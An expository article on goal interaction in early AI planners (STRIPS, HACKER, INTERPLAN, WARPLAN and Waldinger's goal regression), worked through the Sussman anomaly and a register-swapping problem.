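# Goal interaction, clobbering and causal-link protection in early AI planners

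## STRIPS (1971): solving goals one at a time

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies planners, programs that work out in advance how to reach a goal. A planner starts from a description of the current situation, a list of available actions with their effects, and a goal. It produces a plan, which is a sequence of actions that leads from the current situation to the goal.

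Most goals worth planning for have several parts, which can interfere with each other. *Planning and Problem Solving* (Cohen, 1982) gives the example of someone who has to paint a ladder and a ceiling. Nobody can stand on a wet ladder, so the ceiling must come first, but the task as stated gives no hint of an order. A conjunctive goal is a set of facts that must all be true when the plan ends, and goal interaction occurs when an action taken for one part undoes or blocks another. Planners from the early 1970s to the mid-1990s dealt with goal interaction in different ways, and much of the theory of planning came out of that work.

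The first planner in this line was STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver. Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, described it as a planner for Shakey, a mobile robot that moved between rooms and pushed boxes. The way STRIPS represented the world matters more here than the robot, and planning researchers kept using that representation for decades.

### States, actions and goals

The usual test bed for goal interaction is the blocks world, which has a table, a few lettered blocks, and a hand that can lift one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of that block. Fikes and Nilsson ran STRIPS on rooms, doors and boxes instead, but their notation can easily describe the blocks world too.

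A state is the set of facts true in the modelled world at one moment. If block C sits on block A, and A and B sit on the table, the state is

on(C, A), on(A, table), on(B, table), clear(C), clear(B)

where clear(X) means that nothing stands on X. The fact clear(A) is absent because C is in the way. (STRIPS itself, whose authors called a state a "world model", allowed any formula of first-order logic in a state, including general rules. Blocks need only plain facts.)

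An action is a change the planner can make. Its preconditions are the facts that must be true just before anyone can carry it out, its add list holds the facts it makes true, and its delete list holds the facts it makes false. Two actions are enough for blocks:

| | Put X, now on Y, onto block Z | Put X, now on block Y, onto the table |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | on(X, Y), clear(X), clear(Z) | on(X, Y), clear(X) |
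| Add list | on(X, Z), and clear(Y) if Y is a block | on(X, table), clear(Y) |
| Delete list | on(X, Y), clear(Z) | on(X, Y) |

To get the state after an action, the planner removes the facts on the action's delete list and then adds those on its add list. The lecture slides *State-Space Search and the STRIPS Planner* write this as γ(s, a) = (s − effects⁻(a)) ∪ effects⁺(a), where γ(s, a) is the state that results from action a in state s, effects⁻(a) is the delete list and effects⁺(a) is the add list. Moving C to the table in the state above removes on(C, A) and adds on(C, table) and clear(A). A plan may use the same action more than once, so each occurrence of an action in a plan is called a step.

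When C moves to the table, B stays where it is, but a program that reasons purely by logical proof cannot conclude this unless an axiom covers the case. This is the frame problem. Cordell Green had built a planner of this kind, and Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, the technical note that announced the STRIPS program, pointed out that Green's planner needed special axioms for the relations that each action did not affect, such as one stating that objects keep their positions when the robot moves. After every such movement, it might also have to prove again that a given box was still in its place. Nilsson and Fikes avoided this by adopting the convention that an action changes only the facts on its two lists, and every other fact carries over into the next state. Fikes and Nilsson (1993), in *STRIPS, a retrospective*, refer to this convention as the STRIPS assumption. They call their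 original answer to the frame problem "vague and flawed" and credit others with making it precise years later. The convention also requires whoever writes an action to list every change it makes, because the planner does not take account of a change missing from both lists.

A goal is a set of facts that must hold at the end. A solution is any sequence of actions in which each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and whose final state contains the goal facts. Other changes to the final state don't disqualify a plan. For example, a plan that ends with A on B and B on C is a solution even if it also takes apart another tower, as long as the goal doesn't include that tower.

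### The Sussman anomaly

The standard example of goal interaction is the Sussman anomaly, named after Gerald Sussman, who wrote the planner HACKER (1973). At the start, C is on A, and A and B are on the table, as written out above. The goal is on(A, B) and on(B, C), a single tower with A on top. Moving C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B achieves it.

A person sees this at once. The trouble comes from linear planning, which means achieving the two halves of the goal one after the other without mixing their steps. Chapman (1985) explains in *Planning for Conjunctive Goals* why each order fails. If B goes onto C first, A is stuck under both of them. If C is moved aside and A goes onto B first, B cannot go onto C because A is on top of it. Dyer observes in *CS 540 Lecture Notes* that the first and last steps of the good plan belong to the subplan for A on B, while the middle step belongs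 to the subplan for B on C.

### How STRIPS picked its next action

Fikes and Nilsson took their search method from an earlier program, GPS (the General Problem Solver), which looked for a difference between the current state and the goal, then for an action that would reduce it. STRIPS keeps a list of goals with the overall goal at the back. It tests the front goal against the current state. If a fact is missing, STRIPS finds an action with that fact on its add list and puts the action's preconditions at the front of the list as a new goal. Once those preconditions hold, STRIPS applies the action, moves to the resulting state, and returns to the next goal in the list. Textbooks draw the list as a stack, with the newest goal on top. In the actual program, a theorem prover tested the goals, and the unfinished part of a failed proof showed which facts were missing. For blocks problems, the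 test only requires looking up facts in a set.

The method worked well in the domain it was designed for. Asked to push three boxes together, STRIPS returned a plan of four actions: go to box 2, push it to box 1, go to box 3, push it to box 2. Its search explored nothing off the path to that solution. But success depended on which box it pushed in the last step. Pushing box 2 to box 3 would also have put those two next to each other, but it would have separated box 2 from box 1, since the push action deletes the record of what the pushed box was next to.

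An action clobbers an earlier achievement when it makes false a fact that the goal or a later step needs. STRIPS can select such an action because it chooses actions by matching missing facts to their add lists. In a footnote to their retrospective, Fikes and Nilsson call this matching only a rule of thumb, because it ignores the delete lists. An action may add the missing fact and also delete one that the planner already had.

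### Both orders, move by move

Suppose STRIPS starts with the goal on(A, B). Putting A onto B requires A to be clear, so STRIPS moves C to the table and then puts A onto B. It returns to the overall goal and finds that on(B, C) does not hold. Putting B onto C requires B to be clear, so STRIPS moves A to the table, which clobbers on(A, B). It then puts B onto C, finds that the overall goal still fails because on(A, B) no longer holds, and puts A onto B again.

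If STRIPS starts with on(B, C) instead, B and C are both clear, so it puts B directly onto C. To achieve on(A, B), it must then clear A by moving C, which requires taking B off C and undoes the first goal. It puts C on the table and A on B. Now on(B, C) is false and B is under A, the same position as in the first order, and STRIPS recovers in the same way.

| Move | Starting with A on B | Starting with B on C |
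|---|---|---|
| 1 | C to the table | B onto C |
| 2 | A onto B | B to the table (undoes B on C) |
| 3 | A to the table (undoes A on B) | C to the table |
| 4 | B onto C | A onto B |
| 5 | A onto B | A to the table (undoes A on B) |
| 6 | | B onto C |
| 7 | | A onto B |

That makes five moves in one order and seven in the other, against three for the best plan. These figures count moving a block as one step, but many textbooks split it into a grasp and a release (UNSTACK then PUTDOWN, or PICKUP then STACK). The lecture notes *BLOCKS WORLD* do this, and their ten-action plan for the first order is the same as the five-move plan here. The second order would take fourteen actions. The figures also assume that the planner puts an obstructing block on the table. STRIPS could instead have cleared A by putting C on B, which would have made the plan longer.

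STRIPS keeps the overall goal at the back of its goal list and tests it in full before stopping. If a fact has been clobbered, the test finds it as a new difference and STRIPS achieves it again, so the final plan is correct but may be longer than necessary. A simpler version that checked off each half of the goal once, without rechecking, would stop after the fourth move in the first column, with A on the table, and wrongly report success.

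Backtracking could not lead STRIPS to the three-move plan, because neither of its two branches contains that plan. Fikes and Nilsson let the program go back and try other actions, but they also specified that on reaching a new state it tests the front goal immediately and, if the goal holds, applies the waiting action. After C reaches the table, the front goal is the preconditions of putting A onto B. These hold, so STRIPS puts A onto B before pursuing on(B, C). In the other branch, it puts B onto C on the first move. NOAH (1975) avoided the problem by leaving the order of steps open until there was a reason to fix it.

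The blocks puzzle is an outsider's test of STRIPS, but the same fault shows in the 1971 experiments. One task was to turn on a light switch that the robot could reach only from the top of a box. The action needs two facts together, the robot on a box and the box next to the switch. STRIPS went to the box, climbed onto it, climbed off, pushed it to the switch, climbed on again and turned on the light. Four of those six actions would have done. Fikes and Nilsson called the plan "interesting but non-optimal" and blamed the depth-first tendency of the search, meaning its habit of following one line as far as it will go. Their performance figures bear this out: STRIPS applied six actions in the entire search, and all six are in the plan. It took up "robot on a box" before "box next to the switch" and never tried the reverse. (The real Shakey could neither climb boxes nor work switches, so nobody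 had to watch.)

### Triangle tables

While planning, STRIPS kept no record of why each step was there. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson built such a record for finished plans in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (1972). They wanted to save old plans as building blocks for new ones and to supervise the robot as it carried out a plan. For both, they needed to know, for each step, "what its important effects are (as opposed to side effects)" and what the plan needed those effects for.

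Their format was the triangle table. Each step has a column listing the facts it adds, and each row shows which of those facts are still true by the time a given step begins. An extra column on the left holds facts from the starting state that the plan relies on. Their own example has a robot in room R1 fetch a box from room R2. In simplified form:

| | True from the start | Added by step 1 | Added by step 2 |
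|---|---|---|---|
| Before step 1: robot goes through door D1 into R2 | robot in R1; D1 joins R1 and R2 | | |
| Before step 2: robot pushes the box through D1 into R1 | box in R2; D1 joins R1 and R2 | robot in R2 | |
| At the end | the object is a box | | box in R1; robot in R1 |

Fikes and his colleagues marked every fact that the goal or a step's preconditions used. In this table, that is every entry except the robot's location in R1. The robot ends up in R1 because it pushed the box into that room, but neither the goal nor any later step requires it to be there, so its change of location is a side effect in the strict sense. The scheme does not test whether the change matters for any other reason.

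From the marks one can read off, for any point in the plan, the facts that the remaining steps need and will not supply for themselves. Fikes and his colleagues called this set a kernel. For the five-move blocks plan the kernels work out as follows:

| Before | Facts the rest of the plan needs |
|---|---|
| Move 1 (C to the table) | C on A; A and B on the table; B and C clear |
| Move 2 (A onto B) | A and B on the table; A, B and C clear |
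| Move 3 (A to the table) | A on B; B on the table; A and C clear |
| Move 4 (B onto C) | A and B on the table; A, B and C clear |
| Move 5 (A onto B) | B on C; A on the table; A and B clear |
| End | A on B; B on C |

Before each action, PLANEX, the program that carried out plans, checked the kernels from last to first until it found one that was true of the current state of the world. It resumed the plan from there, so the robot would retry a push that had failed and skip steps that chance had made unnecessary. When no kernel was true, PLANEX called STRIPS for a new plan.

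Fikes and colleagues noticed that STRIPS sometimes produced plans in which one step exactly reversed the step before it, and that PLANEX, as a by-product, would skip the pair because the state was the same before and after it. The same rule reduces the five-move plan to the three-move solution. At the start only the first kernel is true, so C goes to the table. All three blocks are then on the table and clear, which makes the identical kernels for moves 2 and 4 true. PLANEX searches from the end, so it reaches move 4 first, and the robot puts B on C and then A on B. With the seven-move plan, PLANEX would begin at the third move and again need only three. It would also skip the needless climb onto the box in the light-switch plan.

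This repairs the execution but not the planning. STRIPS still planned the detour, and a triangle table existed only once the plan was complete. The table recorded the information needed to see in advance that taking A off B would destroy something the goal needed, but Fikes and his colleagues did not use it to choose or order steps while building a plan.

### Long plans and missing plans

People often say that STRIPS "could not solve" the Sussman anomaly, which confuses failing to find a plan with failing to find a minimal one. STRIPS does find a plan for this puzzle, but not a minimal one. In the terms of the Edinburgh slides, a solution is redundant if some of its steps can be removed and what remains is still a solution, and it is minimal if no solution has fewer steps. The five-move and seven-move plans are both solutions, but both are redundant. In either case, removing each move that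 a later move merely reverses, along with the reversal, leaves three moves: C to the table, B onto C, and A onto B.

Other planners of the period found no plan for the anomaly because they treated undone goals differently. HACKER marked an achieved goal as protected so that it could detect when a later action was about to undo it. A planner that refused every such action would get stuck on the anomaly, after two moves if it started with on(A, B) and after one if it started with on(B, C). The textbook problem *Exercise 10.8* concerns noninterleaved planners, which plan for two subgoals separately and put one plan after the other, in either order. The expected answer is that they cannot solve the anomaly, and Dyer's notes agree. Taken literally, though, the definition allows a solution. "C to the table, B onto C" is a plan for on(B, C), although its first move is unnecessary, and adding "A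 onto B" completes the tower in three moves. The anomaly is unsolvable only for noninterleaved planners that add just the steps the current subgoal requires. STRIPS also adds only such steps, since it picks actions solely to supply missing facts, but it can return to a subgoal that it has lost.

Returning to a lost subgoal helps only if the loss is reversible. In the blocks world it always is, because any block that has moved can move back. Copying between computer registers can cause a permanent loss. Suppose register X holds 1, Y holds 2 and Z holds 0, the only action copies one register into another, overwriting what the target held, and the goal is to swap X and Y. To get 2 into X, STRIPS immediately copies Y into X. This erases the only 1, and no sequence of copies can restore it. Starting with the subgoal for Y erases the only 2 in the same way. STRIPS therefore finds no plan at all,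 although a three-step solution exists: copy X into Z, Y into X, and Z into Y. STRIPS misses the first step because copying X into Z does not help get 2 into X. It helps only with getting 1 into Y, and it has to happen before STRIPS would start on that subgoal.

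## HACKER (1973): protecting a goal once it is achieved

STRIPS detects that it has lost a goal only when it retests the whole list, after the damage. HACKER can catch the loss earlier, at the action that is about to cause it. Sussman (1973), in *Progress Report -- Teaching of Procedures*, presents the program as an attempt to build an automatic programmer. He observes that programmers rarely start from nothing. They usually take a program that almost does the job, find out where it misbehaves, and patch it. Similarly, when given a goal in the blocks world, HACKER writes a short program and runs it, and if the run stops with an error, it looks for the fault and edits the program.

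The edited program serves the same purpose as a STRIPS plan, but it uses variables instead of naming particular blocks. A repair HACKER makes while working on A and B therefore also applies to any other pair of blocks.

### Writing a program by repairing one

HACKER moves blocks with a single operation, PUTON, which it treats as a black box. PUTON puts block X on block Y if X has nothing on top of it and Y has room. Otherwise it returns an error message. HACKER begins with one program for getting X onto Y, which only calls PUTON, and a comment on the call lists those two conditions as preconditions. HACKER also has a few facts about blocks, including that a block's top is clear when nothing is on it, and that putting a block somewhere else is enough to get it off the surface it was on.

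Suppose C sits on A, and the goal is on(A, B). PUTON returns an error that names C on A as the obstacle. HACKER goes back to the comment on the call, tests the preconditions, finds one of them false, and adds lines ahead of the call to bring both about. One of these lines asks for a clear top on A, and HACKER has no program for that, so it writes one in four rounds of substitution:

1. A clear top on X means that there is nothing on X.
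2. To get nothing on X, go through the things on X and get each of them off.
3. To get a thing off X, get it onto something other than X.
4. To do that, choose a place where it can go, and put it there.

The selection routine chooses the table, a choice Sussman attributes to the routine's own "magic". Moving C there is an ordinary case of getting one block onto another, so the new program calls the program that HACKER was originally repairing. Because the two programs call each other, they can clear a block with a whole stack on it, although the failure that prompted the repair involved only one obstructing block.

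Sussman kept HACKER's facts about blocks separate from its general "coding tricks", which turn a kind of goal into a kind of program, such as a loop for "get rid of everything that...". He hoped that perhaps 50 tricks would cover almost all programming knowledge.

### Achieve, then protect

One of the tricks handles conjunctive goals. For on(A, B) and on(B, C), HACKER writes:

1. Achieve on(A, B).
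2. Protect on(A, B).
3. Achieve on(B, C).
4. Protect on(B, C).
5. Release both protections.

To "achieve" a fact, HACKER first tests whether it already holds. If it doesn't, HACKER looks for a program that brings it about, and writes one if none exists. Protection puts a fact on a list. While the fact is on the list, PUTON returns an error, called a protection violation, instead of making a move that would falsify it. With only two goals, the fourth line is unnecessary because nothing happens between it and the release, but the trick produces the same pattern for any number of goals.

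HACKER uses the same pattern for preconditions. The repaired program for getting X onto Y clears X and protects its clear top, then makes space on Y and protects that space. It releases both protections just before calling PUTON, because the move uses up the space.

Minsky and Papert (1973), in *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973*, a funding request from the MIT laboratory where Sussman worked, show why preconditions need protection. In their example, a program has to put a blue block on a green block that has a pyramid on it. It takes the pyramid off the green block and puts it on the blue one, which now cannot move. A programmer could add a rule against putting anything on a block that is about to move, but Sussman wanted a rule about programs. Minsky and Papert's version is roughly that before working on a subgoal, a program should protect every known condition that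 the larger goal needs. If the blue block's clear top is protected, the program has to put the pyramid somewhere else.

The code in the progress report is a little weaker than this rule, because it protects each condition only after achieving it, in order. Suppose again that C is on A and the goal is on(A, B). While HACKER is clearing A, it has not yet protected the space on B. C avoids landing there and having to move again only because HACKER chooses to put it on the table. Under the rule in the proposal, HACKER would protect the space on B before moving C.

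When a planner achieves goals in sequence, the earlier ones must stay true while it works on the later ones. Tate (1974), in *Interacting Goals in Problem Solving*, called the time for which a goal must remain true its "holding period". The goal list in STRIPS does not represent this period. In HACKER's code, the period starts at the line that protects the fact and ends at the line that releases it.

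### Making space on a crowded block

Clearing the top of a block has one definition and one program, but making space is less precisely defined. A block in HACKER's world may have room for two others, depending on where they are placed. Sussman gave the program several strategies for making space, none of them certain to work. These strategies come from facts about what "may hurt" the space on a surface. A surface may lack space because it is cluttered, or because the things on it are badly placed, which Sussman calls haphazard.

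A surface is cluttered if it holds objects that are "not on it for a reason". HACKER assumes an object is there for a reason only if the fact that it is on the surface is protected. Sussman justifies this in a parenthesis: if the object were there for a reason, the program that needed it there would have protected it. So if A needs to go on B, but C is on B and nothing protects on(C, B), HACKER treats C as clutter and moves it away. It removes objects only until there is enough room. If A and B are both on C and D has to go there too, HACKER takes off A, tests the space again, and leaves B where it is if D now fits.

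The test keeps HACKER from moving a block it has just placed for its current goal back to the table to make room for the next one. But only a program can set a protection, so HACKER treats a block that a person placed on purpose as clutter. It treats its own earlier work the same way, because the last line of the code for a conjunctive goal releases the protections. When a new request comes in, HACKER may dismantle a tower it built for an earlier request to make space.

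HACKER uses the haphazard strategy to make space when the objects in the way are protected. In Sussman's example, A, B and C are on the table and the goal is to have both A and B on C. HACKER puts A in the middle of C, the most stable position, which leaves no space for B. It cannot treat A as clutter, because on(A, C) is protected. But protection covers only the stated fact, so HACKER can push A towards the edge as long as A does not fall off.

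This repair works, but it moves A twice in a row, first onto C and then across it. HACKER keeps a history of moves and treats two successive moves of the same object as a sign that the first one went to the wrong place. It lets the program finish, then edits the first goal so that A goes straight to the edge. Sussman denies that the edit is only about efficiency. If the goal had also called for D on A and E on B, HACKER might have had to push a whole tower sideways.

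### Swapping two goals

To show how HACKER would debug an interaction between goals, Sussman asks it to build a tower with A on B and B on C. He gives no starting position, so we assume all three blocks start on the table. HACKER writes the five lines above, with on(A, B) first because the definition of a tower lists it first.

Cohen calls the principle behind this the linear assumption and quotes the statement of it in Sussman's thesis, that subgoals "are independent and thus can be sequentially achieved in an arbitrary order". The assumption is often false, as Sussman knew, but Cohen defends it as a heuristic because the number of possible orders grows as the factorial of the number of steps. Ten steps can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so a program that cannot examine them all may as well take any order and repair whatever goes wrong.

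HACKER puts A on B and protects on(A, B). The goal on(B, C) requires B to have a clear top, so the clearing program tries to put A on the table, and PUTON returns a protection violation. HACKER still has the whole chain of calls that led to the failure, with comments giving the purpose of each piece of code. It works back up the chain and checks at each level whether there was an alternative.

| Level, starting from the failed move | Was there another way? |
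|---|---|
| Put A on the table | No. Moving A anywhere else would also break the protection. |
| Clear the top of B | No. B cannot have a clear top while A is on it, so no other method would help. |
| Put B onto C | No. This needs a clear top on B, so making space on C first would change nothing. |
| Achieve on(B, C) | No. The overall goal requires it. |
| Achieve on(A, B) and on(B, C) | Yes. The protection is there only because on(A, B) came first. |

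Sussman adds that a program in PLANNER, a language that tried alternatives automatically, would next have tried making space on C first and failed again. HACKER skips that attempt because the comments show it could not have helped.

HACKER repairs the program by moving the step that undoes a protected goal ahead of the step that achieves that goal. The revised program achieves and protects on(B, C) first, then on(A, B), and builds the tower in two moves. From the same position, STRIPS with on(A, B) first would need four: A onto B, A back to the table, B onto C, and A onto B again. STRIPS would also make the same extra moves the next time, whereas HACKER has changed its general program for three-block towers and starts with the lower pair from then on.

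At the end of the progress report, Sussman says that the debugging knowledge in its last part, including the tower repair and the check for double moves, was "not yet coded". He writes that HACKER at that stage showed "signs of life" and could write some elementary programs by patching. The report first came out in October 1972 as an MIT memo, Sussman's *Teaching of Procedures* (1972). In June 1973, Minsky and Papert still listed the thesis as work for the coming year.

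Sussman's thesis, *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition* (1973), followed in August. It describes HACKER as a problem solver that improves with practice. HACKER keeps its programs in an "Answer Library", indexed by the type of problem each one suits, and writes a new program only when nothing in the library applies. It may then generalize the new program and store it too. Fikes and his colleagues had wanted to reuse old plans in much the same way. Cohen lists HACKER among the planners that repair their plans by reordering the steps, which suggests that the finished work kept the reordering from the paper's example.

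### Where swapping fails

The Sussman anomaly is named after Sussman, but he does not pose it in the progress report. The report includes the anomaly's starting position, with C on A and B beside them, as the one in which HACKER learns to clear a block. It also includes the goal, a tower of A on B on C, but Sussman never asks for the tower from that position.

Sussman calls the repaired tower program "correct", and it does work from most starting positions. If each block carries at most one other, three blocks can stand in thirteen arrangements. Assuming that HACKER always puts obstructing blocks on the table, the repaired program builds the tower from eleven of them. It fails from the two in which A is on the table with C directly on top of it. B is on C in one of these and on the table in the other, which is the anomaly.

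Starting from the anomaly, the program puts B onto C and protects on(B, C). Clearing A for the second goal would mean taking B off C, so PUTON returns a protection violation. HACKER's checks again show that every move was forced and that only the order of the two goals can be changed. Putting on(A, B) first restores the original program, which gets A onto B, protects on(A, B), and runs into the violation that HACKER had originally repaired.

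What happens next depends on whether the blocks return to their starting position when HACKER edits a program and runs it again, which Sussman does not specify. If they do, each order fails and HACKER replaces it with the other, indefinitely. If the blocks stay where they are, the edited program can succeed, because the protection that blocked the last run belonged to the old version. Starting with on(A, B), HACKER would violate the protection after two moves, swap the goals, and end up making the same five moves as STRIPS. Starting with on(B, C), it would swap the goals twice and end up making the same seven moves that STRIPS makes in that order.

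The check for double moves would at least flag the detour, since A goes onto B and comes straight off again. But the remedy, putting the object in its proper place the first time, does not help here, because the first move already put A in its proper place on B.

A swap cannot produce the three-move solution because it moves a goal together with all the steps that serve it, and in that solution the move for on(B, C) falls between the two that serve on(A, B). To reach the solution by editing its program, HACKER would have to move the step that clears A out of the code for on(A, B) and put it before on(B, C), but leave the final move in place.

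## INTERPLAN, WARPLAN and Waldinger's planner (1974–1977): adding a step earlier in the plan

Between 1974 and 1977 three researchers described planners that could place a step for one goal between two steps for another, as the three-move solution to the anomaly requires. Austin Tate and David Warren worked at the University of Edinburgh, and Richard Waldinger worked at SRI, where Fikes and Nilsson had built STRIPS. All three planners still kept the steps of a plan in a single sequence.

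Warren (1974), in *WARPLAN*, credits Tate with first noticing that linear planners cannot solve the puzzle optimally, although Sussman's thesis already contained the puzzle as an "anomalous situation". Tate (1975), in *Interacting Goals and Their Use*, reports that HACKER meets a protection violation in each goal order, then allows the violation and arrives at the same result as STRIPS.

### INTERPLAN: bringing one precondition forward

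Tate came to the anomaly from a harder puzzle, Donald Michie's Keys and Boxes problem. A robot that cannot sense anything has to take a red object outside. Red objects lie at the door, but the robot can leave only if there is also a key there. The keys are in one of two boxes, and the robot does not know which. Its pickup action takes an unknown selection of whatever is at a place, so if it brought the keys to the door first, mixing them with the red objects, it could never again be sure of picking up something red. Tate (1974), in *INTERPLAN*, gives a sixteen-action plan in which the robot carries red objects from the door to the table, brings the contents of both boxes to the door, and then returns to the table for the red objects.

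STRIPS and HACKER can reverse two goals, or two preconditions of the same action, but they cannot mix the two levels. For two goals with two preconditions each, reversals at each level give eight possible orders, whereas mixing the levels freely gives 80 orders in which each precondition comes before its own goal. Solving the anomaly requires one of the other 72, because clear(A), a precondition for on(A, B), has to come before the top-level goal on(B, C). To avoid searching all 80, Tate kept the linear assumption as a first guess and used each failure to decide which other order to try.

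INTERPLAN keeps a list of goals and preconditions in the order it will work on them, which Tate calls the "approach". Each entry has a holding period. A top-level goal must hold from the moment the planner achieves it until the end of the plan, and a precondition must hold until the action that needs it. (Tate's *Generating Project Networks*, which describes a later planner, calls this period a "range".) A clash occurs when achieving one entry makes another false within its holding period.

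Suppose INTERPLAN has achieved goal G1, and achieving P, a precondition for goal G2, makes G1 false. It has two ways to continue:

1. Reverse the goals, so that all the work on G2 comes before G1.
2. Move only P, to the place immediately before G1.

Tate called the second option "promoting" the precondition. In later planners, "promotion" means moving a step later in the plan, so "bringing forward" is a clearer name here. He moved P no further than necessary, because it could clash with each additional goal it passed. P may still clash with an earlier goal and have to move again, and any subgoals between P and G2 may have to move with it.

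Tate printed INTERPLAN's trace for the anomaly. His version of the blocks world has a single action that clears everything off a block.

| Approach | Actions tried | Clash | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| on(A, B), on(B, C) | Clear A; A onto B; clear B | Clearing B undoes on(A, B) | Reverse the goals |
| on(B, C), on(A, B) | B onto C; clear A | Clearing A undoes on(B, C) | Bring clear(A) forward |
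| clear(A), on(B, C), on(A, B) | Clear A; B onto C; A onto B | None | Finished |

Moving a precondition earlier would not have helped after the first clash, because on(A, B) and clear(B) can never be true together, whatever order the planner achieves them in. The facts in the second clash, on(B, C) and clear(A), are compatible. They clashed only because B was on C when the planner cleared A.

INTERPLAN went back to the starting state after each clash, so it applied eight actions to find a three-action plan. The run took about two seconds of processor time. Cohen classes INTERPLAN, Waldinger's system and HACKER as planners that repair a plan by reordering its steps. That description fits INTERPLAN loosely, since it reorders the goals and then plans again. Tate defends this choice in *Using Goal Structure to Direct Search in a Problem Solver* (1975), arguing that the structure of goals is simpler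 and more meaningful than the sequence of actions.

### WARPLAN: trying the end first, then earlier points

Warren wrote WARPLAN during the last two weeks of a visit to Marseille. It consists of 46 clauses in PROLOG, a language in which a program is a set of logical statements. He reported that it solved some standard problems about eight times as fast as STRIPS.

His memo also defines linear planning more strictly. A linear planner, in his sense, joins a plan for the first goal to a plan for the second, and neither plan may contain a step that its own goal does not need. This closes the loophole in the textbook definition of noninterleaved planning.

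WARPLAN always takes the goals in the order given. If a goal is not yet true, it picks an action that adds the missing fact and tries to put it at the end of the current plan, which Warren calls extension. The action must not delete any protected fact, and its preconditions must be consistent with the protected facts. If extension fails, WARPLAN tries insertion, which places the new action somewhere before the plan's last action. That last action must not delete the new fact.

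Moving to an earlier point changes which facts need protection. If P is the set of protected facts after the last action V, the set before V is

P′ = (P − add(V)) ∪ pre(V)

where add(V) is V's add list and pre(V) is its preconditions. Facts that V supplies do not have to be true before it, but V's own preconditions do. WARPLAN then tries to put the new action at the end of the shortened plan, and if that fails, it steps back over another action in the same way.

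For the anomaly, WARPLAN starts its plan as STRIPS does, by moving C to the table and A onto B, and protects on(A, B). To achieve on(B, C), it then selects the action "B onto C".

| Where WARPLAN tries "B onto C" | Protected facts at that point | Result |
|---|---|---|
| After A onto B | on(A, B) | Fails: B must be clear, but A has to stay on it |
| Between C to the table and A onto B | on(A, table), clear(A), clear(B) | Succeeds: the move leaves all three true |

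The finished plan moves C to the table, B onto C, and A onto B. If the goals come in the other order, WARPLAN starts with "B onto C" and can insert "C to the table" before it, which leads to the same plan. INTERPLAN discards its moves after each clash, but WARPLAN keeps every action and only adds more.

This can make plans longer than necessary. Warren also ran a five-block problem in which C starts on A, E starts on D, and B starts on the table. The goal is a tower with A at the top and E at the bottom. WARPLAN found a six-move plan in 52 seconds, almost without backtracking. Five moves are enough, because C can go straight from A to D once D is on E. But WARPLAN had put C on the table while achieving on(A, B), the first goal in the list, and that move stayed in the plan.

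Warren outlined a proof that WARPLAN's search space contains every plan without unnecessary steps, but the program searched depth-first and could miss some of them. In his example of a plan that is hard to reach, a robot has to end up in room 2 and next to a box that starts in room 1. The best plan is to go to the box, push it through the door (which in this domain leaves the robot not next to it), and go to the box again. Since WARPLAN never removes an action, it can find this plan only if its first partial plan is already part of it. If the first goal is to be in room 2, WARPLAN would therefore have to get the robot there by pushing the box through the door, even though the robot could simply walk. Warren called that "a rather unlikely solution" and blamed working out one goal in full detail before looking at the next.

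He also considered the fixed order of steps a deficiency. In the five-block plan, C and E both go to the table early, and either can go first. WARPLAN picks one order, which restricts whoever carries out the plan, and its search treats the other order as a different plan.

### Waldinger: working a goal back through an action

Waldinger (1981), in *Achieving Several Goals Simultaneously*, a reprint of a paper from 1977, takes the same general line: make a plan for one goal, then modify it so that it achieves the second as well. The calculation associated with his planner is goal regression. Given a set of facts G that must be true after an action a, regression finds the facts that must be true before a. If a deletes any fact in G, no earlier state will do. Otherwise

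R(G, a) = (G − add(a)) ∪ pre(a)

Warren's rule for protected facts has the same form. A planner can regress the whole goal, including the part that the plan has not yet achieved.

The finished plan for on(A, B) is "C to the table, A onto B". The full goal is on(A, B) and on(B, C). Its regression through the last move, A from the table onto B, goes as follows:

1. The move deletes on(A, table) and clear(B). Neither is in the goal, so regression is possible.
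2. The move adds on(A, B), so that fact need not be true beforehand. This leaves on(B, C).
3. The move's preconditions are on(A, table), clear(A) and clear(B), which join the set.

So the tower will be complete after the last move if four facts are true before it: on(B, C), on(A, table), clear(A) and clear(B). Once C is on the table, only on(B, C) is missing. Moving B onto C makes it true. The preconditions of this move, on(B, table), clear(B) and clear(C), hold at that point, and it deletes only on(B, table) and clear(C), which are not among the four facts. The planner can therefore insert it between the other two moves without changing them.

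Regression also shows why the new move cannot go at the end. Working the full goal back through "B onto C" gives on(A, B), on(B, table), clear(B) and clear(C). B cannot be clear with A on it, so no plan that starts from a possible state can end with that move. HACKER and INTERPLAN have to try the bad order before they detect the conflict, but with regression the contradiction appears as soon as the planner works out what must be true before the move.

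The four facts before "A onto B" are the same as the kernel for the last move of the five-move plan. In general, a kernel is the goal regressed through all the remaining steps. Fikes and his colleagues computed kernels only for finished plans, but a planner can also regress the goal through an incomplete plan and use the result to decide where to add a new step.

Inserting a step can change every state after it, so a planner that stored a full list of facts for each state would have to revise all the later lists. WARPLAN avoids this by storing only the actions. To check whether a fact holds at some point, it works back through the plan from there. The fact holds if WARPLAN finds an action that added it, or finds it in the starting state, without first passing an action that deleted it. Waldinger used what he called a "skeleton model", which represents a changing world in a way that allows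 the plan to be modified later. He argued that this also made actions with far-reaching effects easier to represent.

### Exchanging two registers

STRIPS finds no plan for exchanging the values of two registers, because its first copy overwrites a value that the second copy needs. In this problem, register X holds 1, Y holds 2 and Z holds 0, and the goal is X = 2 and Y = 1. Tate wrote in his thesis that until recently planners had handled such problems only with advance knowledge that the exchange needs a spare register, or by searching a much larger space.

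The planner finds the spare register by regression, without a rule about it. After a copy from R into S, S holds whatever R held before, and the other registers are unchanged. So the planner regresses a fact about S through the copy by replacing S with R.

Suppose the planner begins with "copy Y into X", which achieves X = 2. It first checks whether it could achieve Y = 1 before this copy. Regressing X = 2 and Y = 1 through the copy gives Y = 2 and Y = 1, which is impossible, so a step that puts 1 into Y has to come afterwards. That step must copy from a register that holds 1. The register cannot be X, which has to hold 2 by then, and copying Y into itself achieves nothing. Only Z is left, although it does not yet hold 1. The planner adds "copy Z into Y" at the end and works back from there:

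| Point in the plan | What must be true |
|---|---|
| End | X = 2, Y = 1 |
| Before "copy Z into Y" | X = 2, Z = 1 |
| Before "copy Y into X" | Y = 2, Z = 1 |
| Before "copy X into Z" | Y = 2, X = 1 |

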